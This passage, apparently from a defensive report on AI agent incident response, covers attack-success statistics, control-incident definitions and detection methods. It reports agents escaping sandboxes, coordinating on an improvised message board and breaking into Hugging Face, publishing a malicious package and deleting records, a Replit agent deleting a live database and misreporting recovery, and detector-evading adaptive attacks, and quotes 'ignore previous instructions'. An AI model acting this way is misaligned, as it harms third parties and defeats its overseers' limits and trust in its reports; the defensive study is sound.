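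Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable, and it cut one agent's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. These were open models, well behind today's best. Stronger models may be steadier, but the Princeton researchers tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attribute to their having more ways to approach a task.

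Runs of the same attack may diverge before the agent does anything visible. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) describes ten runs of each of 739 questions on a company's document search system. Most differences between runs started when the system planned what to look up. If a hostile document is in the company's files, that plan determines whether the model sees it.

### Random, unrepeatable and unpredictable

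"Non-deterministic", "non-reproducible" and "unpredictable" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A system is non-deterministic if the same input can produce different outputs. An incident is non-reproducible if investigators cannot make it happen again. A system is unpredictable if nobody can say how it will respond to an input they haven't tried.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A model that samples with a known seed is random by design, but its operator can reproduce every run. A die is non-deterministic, but a casino can accurately predict how often it will show a six. A hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, always gives the same result for the same file, but nobody can guess the fingerprint of an altered file without computing it.

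A language model on deterministic servers would, like the hash function, return the same output for the same input. With a saved copy of the context, the handler could replay the invoice and watch the agent make the wrong payment again. This would help the investigation, and it would help developers find which part of the context mattered. But the replay covers only that invoice. If the attacker rewrites the hidden sentence or changes the date, the model receives a new input and may respond differently. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with timeouts and malformed data but failed when someone reworded the same request.

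Deterministic servers could even help an attacker who knew the whole context, because a wording that worked once would work every time. But an outsider seldom knows what else the agent will read, so they would still have some uncertainty about whether the attack would work.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a hostile invoice redirects a payment with probability p on each independent attempt, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

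| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an agent that resists 99% of hostile invoices is still likely to pay a thief who sends 100 of them.

The formula is only an approximation, because attempts are rarely independent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports results for five attacks on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, success within 25 attempts would have been practically certain. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same pattern. Without safeguards,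 attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

An average success rate hides differences between targets. If an attack works 20% of the time on half of all companies' agents and never on the rest, the average rate is 10%. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average rate and k the number of attempts, then predicts near-certain success after 100 attempts, but the attacker will get into only half the companies. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated jailbreak risk more accurately by letting the success rate vary between targets. The share of targets the attack has not yet broken then shrinks roughly as a power of k, much more slowly than (1 − p)^k. From 100 attempts per target, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts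 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, against 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one of two attacks was better on the first attempt but no longer better by the 15th, so rankings based on single attempts can mislead.

Attempts can also affect one another, which can make the formula too optimistic. An agent with a memory may save hostile text from a failed attack and act on it later. An attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the attack. When CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%.

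### What a clean retest proves

Suppose a developer changes the agent's instructions, runs the hostile invoice again, and sees the agent pay the right supplier. If the attack worked only 1% of the time before the change, the agent would have paid the right supplier in about 99 of 100 runs anyway, so this one retest is almost no evidence that the change worked.

Several hundred clean runs give a tighter upper bound on the attack's true success rate. If that rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but can't tell whether it is zero or 0.8%.

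The rarer a failure is, the more test runs it takes to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1%, about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the requirement for one failure in a billion at roughly three billion. Smaller tests can easily miss a flaw, since one that appears in 0.1% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in 520 runs.

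It takes even more runs to show that a repair has improved the agent. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after the change. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The team needs about 2,300 runs of each version to tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 1%, and about 4,700 to tell 1% from 0.5%. At five minutes a run, 2,300 runs take about eight days of agent time, though a team can run many at once. The runs also require a simulated inbox and payment system, since a successful attack on live systems would send real money.

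These numbers assume independent runs. Testers often make their attacks by rewording a few templates, so the results within each family tend to agree. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per family and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 runs per family and a modest correlation of 0.1, 300 runs count as about 88 independent runs. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

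The bound also applies only to the kind of input tested. Three hundred clean runs with the original invoice are weak evidence about an invoice with a different hidden sentence, and a fix that only warns about the original wording could easily pass such a test.

For attacks with several steps, the conclusions testers can draw from repeated runs also depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for agents attempting dangerous tasks. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten test runs at each step. The testers want 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The results support that claim for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Agents that save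 notes between sessions can be closer to the second case, so their testers need more runs without a success to support the same claim.

### Setting a pass threshold

CoSAI advises teams to validate a repaired AI system against thresholds before returning it to full service. For an agent under attack, a useful threshold states what counts as a failure, the highest acceptable failure rate, the confidence required, the range of inputs, and the number of runs and how many may fail.

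The acceptable attack success rate should depend on what an attacker can do. Suppose the company thinks an attacker could send 100 hostile invoices before anyone noticed, and it will accept at most a 10% chance that one of them succeeds. The table above gives a rate of about 0.1% per invoice. By the rule of three, the team then needs 3,000 runs without a successful attack, over many wordings. Allowing one failure raises this to about 4,700 runs for the same assurance. An agent that only drafts replies for a clerk to check might need 300 runs without a successful attack.

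The team has to set these numbers before it starts, because almost any agent will eventually pass if the team repeats the test until it gets a clean result.

### Severity scores

Security teams decide what to repair first partly by severity score. The most common standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates a flaw from 0 to 10 according to how an attacker reaches it, what access the attack requires and how much damage it does. Version 4.0 has an on-or-off setting for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, including those that may take several tries. A flaw that can be exploited on half of attempts and one that can be exploited once in 10,000 attempts can therefore receive the same score.

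OWASP has been working on a scoring system for AI agents. Its early drafts, from 2025, start with the CVSS score and adjust it for features such as autonomy, memory and non-deterministic behaviour. These features describe the agent as a whole, so the score doesn't record how often a particular attack succeeds.

Adding a success rate to the score would help, but the rate is not fixed for a given flaw. Kaur notes that it depends on the model, how testers provoke the failure and what they count as a failure, among other things. The agent's instructions and tools also affect it, so a rate measured by the vendor may not hold for a customer. An average across different attacks is also a poor guide. Among the five attacks CAISI tested, getting the agent to download and run a malicious program was both frequent and dangerous. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI still considered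 it serious. A team would do better to record the successes and attempts for each harmful outcome, with the model version and date, next to the ordinary score.

### Bug reports that a vendor cannot reproduce

A researcher reports an attack that works in 2% of attempts. A vendor employee tries it ten times, sees it fail each time and closes the report. At that rate, ten failures in a row happen 82% of the time, so this outcome was likely even though the report was correct. The vendor would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

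*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter test. It counts a jailbreak as successful only if all k attempts work, and the share that qualifies falls as k grows. This is a reasonable way to measure an attack's reliability, but it would be dangerous as a rule for accepting bug reports. An attack that works half the time has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten of ten attempts, but an attacker who tries it ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

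A good report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, the full context, the model version and the settings. One recorded success proves that the agent can fail this way, and a saved log of the run can partly substitute for reproducing the attack. The vendor still needs repeated runs to estimate how often the failure happens and to check whether its fix worked.

### What safety engineering can offer

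Engineers dealt with intermittent faults long before language models. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. If two cash machines check the same account at the same moment, both may allow a withdrawal even though the account holds only enough for one. The fault may appear once in thousands of tries, and attackers have long repeated such attempts until one succeeded. Makers of aircraft and reactors have also worked with failure rates for decades.

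Much of that experience carries over. The Princeton University submission cites IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems that ties the acceptable probability of failure to the consequences, and nuclear risk assessment, which estimates how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. The researchers also recommend repeated runs, deliberate changes to the inputs, and new tests at regular intervals, because vendors update their models often. They expect agents working alone in critical infrastructure to need success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and in March 2026 they judged that none came close. By the rule of three, showing a 99.999% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

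Other parts of the method fit less well. A programmer who finds a race condition can usually add a lock that makes one operation wait for the other, and then has reason to expect that the fault is gone. Nobody has an equivalent fix for a model that reads hostile text. Failure rates also assume that repeated trials sample a stable process. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that this assumption already holds poorly for language models and even less well for agents, whose early variations carry through to later steps. The largest difference from mechanical wear is that an attacker can search for the input on which an agent fails most often.

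Ordinary code around the model makes part of an agent's behavior deterministic. If a program allows payments only to accounts on the supplier register, a tester can check that rule with a few cases and expect the same results next time. Repeated runs are then necessary only for what the rule leaves open, such as the registration of new suppliers. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that for conventional programs, if a proof covers all but a small share of the inputs, the overall failure rate is that share multiplied by the failure rate within it. For an invoice agent, a 1% failure rate on the one invoice in 1,000 that comes from a new supplier would mean one bad payment in 100,000 invoices. That calculation works for honest mistakes, but an attacker would send only invoices from new suppliers, and each would have a 1% chance of causing a bad payment.

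## Harmful actions that nobody instructed

Suppose the invoice agent can't find the purchase order for a supplier's bill. It is supposed to leave a note for the clerk, but instead it searches a shared folder, finds a manager's password, logs in to the purchasing system, creates an order for the right amount and pays the bill. The supplier is honest and the invoice contains no hidden text. An incident handler who follows the SQL injection playbook will look for an intruder's address, account and files, and will find only the company's own agent working on the clerk's request.

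An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. In 2026, several AI developers reported that their models had taken such actions against real companies, and three US agencies gave the resulting incidents a name.

### The definitions of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and evaluation. They write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI because of an executive order on official vocabulary. According to The National Law Review, the agencies define an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. The operator must have imposed the compromised measures, explicitly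 or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near-miss is an event that didn't become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The word "implicit" makes the definition much broader. Few companies would think to write down that an invoice agent must not use a manager's password, but the agent in the example still crossed a limit its operator took for granted. The word "significant" narrows the definition, and would presumably exclude an agent that opens the wrong folder and closes it.

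The definition doesn't require damage or a computer break-in. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movements of physical equipment, as well as exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake.

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents, so an ordinary business can use their definitions.

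### Source and target

The agencies contrast their definition of a control incident with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident that Nelson and colleagues use. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company.

| | Cybersecurity incident (US statute) | SI control incident |
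|---|---|---|
| The system's role | Target | Source |
| What has to happen | Danger to information or a system without lawful authority, or a breach of law or policy | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight |
| Attacker | Possible but not required | None directed the action |
| Events that stop short | Covered if the danger is imminent | Near-misses, including reasonably foreseeable risks |
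| A case outside the other definition | Ransomware planted by a criminal | A robot arm that an agent moves without permission, with no effect on data |

Read literally, the statute already covers some uninstructed actions, since the invoice agent's use of a manager's password would surely breach a security policy. But existing playbooks deal with attackers, so handlers have few prepared steps for cases where the system itself did the harm.

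### Why prompt injection falls outside

The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed it. They treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model, one trained to misbehave on a signal, the same way. Excluding these cases makes practical sense because they need a different response. If hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment, the handler can look for that text, and the attacker may be sending it to other companies. There is no outsider to block when an agent takes a harmful action on its own, and the same model may do it again whenever a task puts it in a similar position.

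At the first alert, however, the handler usually doesn't know which kind of case it is. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article in which an expert from the identity security firm BeyondTrust makes this objection. An agent's intent is often unknown during the incident, but the investigator does have the account it used, its permissions and a list of its actions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot for companies that might become victims.

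The exclusion could also divide responsibility within a company. NIST is considering two parts for its revised SP 800-61, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and one for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk. If a company splits its teams the same way, some cases could fall between them:

- The security team finds no hostile text and closes the case, while the team that runs the agent assumes that security is still investigating.
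- Hostile text asks only for a customer list, and the agent breaks into a second system to get it. The attacker supplied the goal and the agent chose the crime.
- The agent acts on a misleading page that contains no instruction, like the payroll provider's one-sided article.
- One company's control incident is another company's break-in. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported an attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

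In TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicts that internal breaches of company policy, rather than attacks, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. His figure includes employees who share too much information or misuse the tools, as well as agents that misbehave.

### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

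In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack vulnerable software. The agents worked in a sandbox isolated from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems, and could reach the outside only through a proxy that installed software packages. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

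According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the exercises. In one instance, a model combined stolen credentials with other unknown flaws to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers, aiming to copy the answers from the company's production database.

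OpenAI at first called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyper-focused" on solving the benchmark. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had initially seen a security issue, but concluded as the investigation went on that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. "Misaligned" means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended. OpenAI's technical report connects the episode with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers didn't want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop among the contributing factors.

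This is a clear case under the October definitions. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, but only inside the exercise, and the sandbox was an explicit limit. For Hugging Face, it was also an ordinary cybersecurity incident, with stolen credentials and an intruder in the database.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026 and identified a fourth incident in August. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but the models did have access because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.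 The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise and carried on. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

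During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document indicating that its target would install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. To get the email address it needed to register, it looked for a phone number, tried and failed to find money to pay for one, and finally used a free disposable email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Early in its reasoning, the model had described publishing to the real PyPI as "NOT okay", but it then concluded that everything was simulated.

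An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one company's application through an exposed debug page and SQL injection. It stopped when it determined that the machine was real. In the fourth case, which Anthropic has studied least, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It withdrew that judgement in September because the company had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Biased reasoning means reading evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness means pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

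The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies classed 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the systems as real in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered text. Around the point where the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of replays that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but the share that then acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

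Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload in every replay. In 22% of those replays, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Instructions also became less effective within a few turns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

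These experiments cover one long run, and the model had already been pursuing a harmful plan for much of it. Anthropic graded the results with other models. The experiments still weaken the July explanation, because a model that simply believed the false prompt should have changed course as contrary evidence accumulated. The false prompt also mattered, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. It considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack.

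### Other developers and an ordinary company

Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, according to TechRadar. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates that the true number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Not all of these were break-ins. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which matches the agencies' example of unauthorised messages to outsiders.

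Ordinary companies have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the programming platform Replit. Although Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted the application's live database and then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. The agent already had access to the database, so it could delete the data without using a stolen password or exploiting an unknown flaw.

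### How often it happens

The published rates come from very different designs.

| Measurement | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cybersecurity challenge with deliberate internet access and some safeguards off | Unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%) |
| Anthropic's replica of its own incident | Simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs for Mythos 5, and about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
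| Anthropic's July search of past tests | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | Six runs that broke into real organisations (one in 23,500) |

The British test produced 19 unauthorised actions. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. "Control incident" seems a better label for the episode than "near-miss", the term used in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The October definition depends on whether the agent compromised its operator's limits, and the agent had already contacted a real person under a false name. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had intended the internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain this case.

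None of these figures is the rate for an invoice agent. The first two come from tests that gave models a strong reason to misbehave, and the testers chose how often that reason came up. For daily work, the rate of such misconduct is roughly:

share of tasks that tempt the agent × rate of misconduct when tempted

Suppose one invoice in 10,000 leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish, and the agent then breaks a rule 30% of the time. The overall rate is 3 in 100,000, so a company that processes 5,000 invoices a day would see about one case a week. Applying the 30% rate to every invoice would give 1,500 cases a day. A company can estimate how often its agent would have no permitted way to finish by counting how often tasks in its own records ran into a missing document, a refused permission or a contradictory instruction.

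The second factor also changes outside the laboratory. Testers remove safeguards that customers normally have, so their results may be too high for released products. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. The one-in-23,500 figure may be too low because it counts every run in which Claude could have got online, including those in which it may never have looked for a way out. The July search also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident.

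### When agents copy one another

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, but at OpenAI the conduct spread between agents. They were in separate sandboxes, but all could reach Artifactory, the software store behind the proxy, and in May some began using it to leave messages for one another. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 agents working together on this improvised message board to cheat on their test. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's outline of events, the board was wiped and rebuilt before the intrusion.

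Agents that share methods can turn one rare failure into many. If 1,200 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70%, and the expected number of escapes is 1.2. But if the first agent to succeed posts its method, all the others can use it. The failures of the 700 attackers at Hugging Face were therefore not independent, and dividing 700 by 1,200 doesn't give the chance that a lone agent would have attacked.

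OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, and many companies set up agents to divide work and pass on results. But one agent's post becomes part of another agent's context and can steer it. If no attacker is involved, the second agent's action is still uninstructed, because the first agent is neither the operator nor an adversary. If the first agent picked up the idea from a hostile web page, the instruction came indirectly from an attacker. An investigator who reads only the second agent's messages could put the incident in the wrong category.

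### Four hard cases

The two definitions sort some incidents cleanly and leave others to judgement.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent obeys injected text | Yes | No, because an adversary directed the action |
| An agent told that it is in a simulation attacks a real system | Yes, for the owner of that system | Yes, if the attack went beyond the task |
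| A clean-up task deletes too much | Probably, though the agent had permission to delete | Yes, if the deletion was significant and crossed a limit, even an unwritten one |
| An agent misreads an ambiguous order | Only if the result endangers systems or breaks a law or policy | No, if the reading was reasonable |

In the first case, the agent can still appear to be acting on its own. In July 2025 an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt that told the agent to delete files, shut down cloud servers and remove cloud data. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). A patch could remove this particular prompt because it came with the product. Because someone had written the prompt, any resulting deletion would count as an attack, even if the damage resembled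 what happened at Replit.

In the second case, the operator did order an attack, but on a fictional company. Attacking a real company was not part of the task, even if the model believed the target was simulated. The agencies' own examples include exploiting a weakness that somebody introduced by mistake, and an accidental internet connection fits that description well. Mythos 5's actions easily fit the definition. Opus 4.7's are harder to classify, because its prompt named no permitted systems and the real company had the same name as its target. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when clues in the transcript indicated that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of scope would have prevented at least some of the harm.

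For the clean-up task, suppose a clerk asks the agent to delete old test records and it also deletes last year's real invoices. The statute covers the company's loss of availability of its data, but only if the agent acted "without lawful authority". That condition may not be met, because the agent used permissions that the company had given it. The control definition handles this case better, because a limit on what to delete can be implicit in the request. The Replit case was easier still, because the agent broke Lemkin's explicit order to change nothing without permission.

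The last case is the least settled. A clerk tells an agent to "close the old supplier accounts", meaning those that nobody has used for years. The agent closes every account opened before this January, including those of suppliers who deliver each week. The instruction supports both readings, and the agent's log would be the same whether the event is an ordinary business error or a control incident. If a careful employee could have made the same mistake, it is a business error. If a careful employee would have noticed last week's deliveries and asked first, the company can argue that checking was an implicit limit on the task and treat the event as a control incident.

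## How an organisation can notice that an agent has gone wrong

If an agent closes the accounts of suppliers who deliver every week, one of them will soon call to complain. Other failures prompt no such complaint. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

The SQL injection playbook can start from an alert because injection strings leave a recognisable pattern in the logs. Hostile text aimed at an agent can look like routine business mail, as it did in EchoLeak, and an agent that breaks a rule without an attacker has received no hostile text at all. A security team therefore has to look in more places, including the agent's inputs and outputs, its actions, decoys that no legitimate run would touch, and the model's written reasoning.

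### Matching known phrases

The simplest method is to scan whatever the agent is about to read for phrases that have appeared in attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and block or report any match. David C advises developers to be wary of this approach because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

Pattern matching works better for databases than for language models. In a text field, only a few characters have a special meaning to the database, and an attacker has to use one of them to break out of the field, so a filter can look for those characters. A language model may act on a request in almost any wording. If a hidden sentence has twenty words and the attacker can choose among three alternatives for each, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of it, before any translation or reordering. The attacker needs only one working version that the filter's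 list misses.

Phrase lists also raise false alarms. David C's article quotes "ignore previous instructions" as an example, so an agent that read the article for an employee would set off the filter.

Pattern matching is still useful once handlers have found the exact text behind an incident, because they can search other mailboxes and the agent's saved notes for copies of it. Pattern rules are also easy to add, and *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, reports that Google runs them alongside its other safeguards for Gemini.

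### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here hostile and harmless. Developers train it on examples of both, so it can flag wording that resembles known attacks without matching them exactly. A company can use it to check what the agent reads or produces. A check on outgoing mail might catch leaked customer data even when nobody attacked the agent.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, on twelve published defences, including four such detectors. A program wrote an attack text, tried it on the protected system, scored the result and based its next attempts on the most successful texts. After each attempt, the program also received the detector's verdict and confidence score.

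The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. A contest with over 500 participants produced 123 texts that got past a detector even under the strictest setting. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

Another detector in the study, Data Sentinel, gives a model a secret word to repeat, followed by the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably overridden the instruction. The adaptive attacks also evaded this detector.

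Many of the successful texts looked harmless and didn't openly try to override the user. A detector that examines such a text on its own has little evidence that it is malicious. For example, "Please note our new bank account" can appear in both a genuine invoice and a forged one, so a stricter detector would flag both.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, since few real attackers see a confidence score after every attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave theirs ample computing power. But a criminal can buy a common detector and practise against it in private. Newer detectors may do better than those of 2025, though a vendor's results on a fixed set of old attacks would be poor evidence of that. One defence in the study, which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive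 ones. A buyer should ask how a detector performed against people who knew how it worked. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer among several, because they are easy to install and stop some crude attacks.

### Why a good detector can be useless

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Take a company whose agents run one million sessions a month, ten of which contain an attack. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions. Each month it raises 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

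P(attack | alarm) = d × a / [d × a + f × (1 − a)]

Here a is the share of sessions that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The result is about 0.095%, or one real attack in every 1,050 alarms. If each alarm takes an analyst ten minutes, the company needs about ten full-time analysts to find nine or ten attacks.

Catching more attacks hardly changes this, because a detector that caught every attack would add only one true alarm every two months. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Against an adaptive attacker who succeeds 90% of the time, the company would find at most one of the ten attacks and still have the 10,000 false alarms.

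The company gets fewer false alarms if it raises an alert only when a suspicious session also leads to a consequential action, such as a payment to a new account, a mass deletion or an email sending files to an outsider. Suppose 2,000 of the million sessions end in a payment to an account the company has never paid before, and all ten attacks aim for such a payment.

| When the team gets an alert | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
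|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags any session | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two independent detectors both flag a session | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The detector flags a session that pays a new account | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
| The same, but the detector wrongly flags 5% of these sessions | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

The second row is optimistic because two classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes. The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, since legitimate invoices with new bank details look more like fraud than other invoices do. Even so, an analyst who finds one real attack in every eleven alarms will keep reading them.

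The company could also drop the detector for these sessions and have a clerk phone every new payee. At ten minutes a call, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, or two full-time jobs. The calls catch forged accounts however well the attacker has disguised the text, provided the clerk uses a phone number from the company's own records and the payment waits for the call.

Alerts tied to actions miss some failures, because somebody has to list the consequential actions in advance. The payroll provider's one-sided web page leads only to a recommendation, which a sensible list would not include.

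### Comparing actions with the task and the past

An organisation can also check each tool call against what the task requires. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies also want operators to define each agent's security boundary and permitted actions. Monitoring software can check the agent's actions against that definition.

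The invoice agent's scope would be reading mail, fetching purchase orders, making payments and leaving notes. When the agent looked for a manager's password in a shared folder, an ordinary program could have flagged the search without judging any text. This check works whether or not there is an attacker. Defining the scope also makes some of the operator's implicit limits explicit, so it is easier to decide later whether an event was a control incident.

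The check misses harmful actions within the agent's scope, such as a payment to a thief by an agent that is supposed to make payments. The program also has to look at the details of the call, for instance by comparing the account number with the supplier register.

A defence called MELON tests whether the user's request caused a tool call by running the agent twice, first with that request and then with a harmless instruction to summarise the material from the first run. If the agent makes the same call both times, an instruction in the material probably caused it. For example, MELON would flag an invoice that made the agent email the customer list in both runs.

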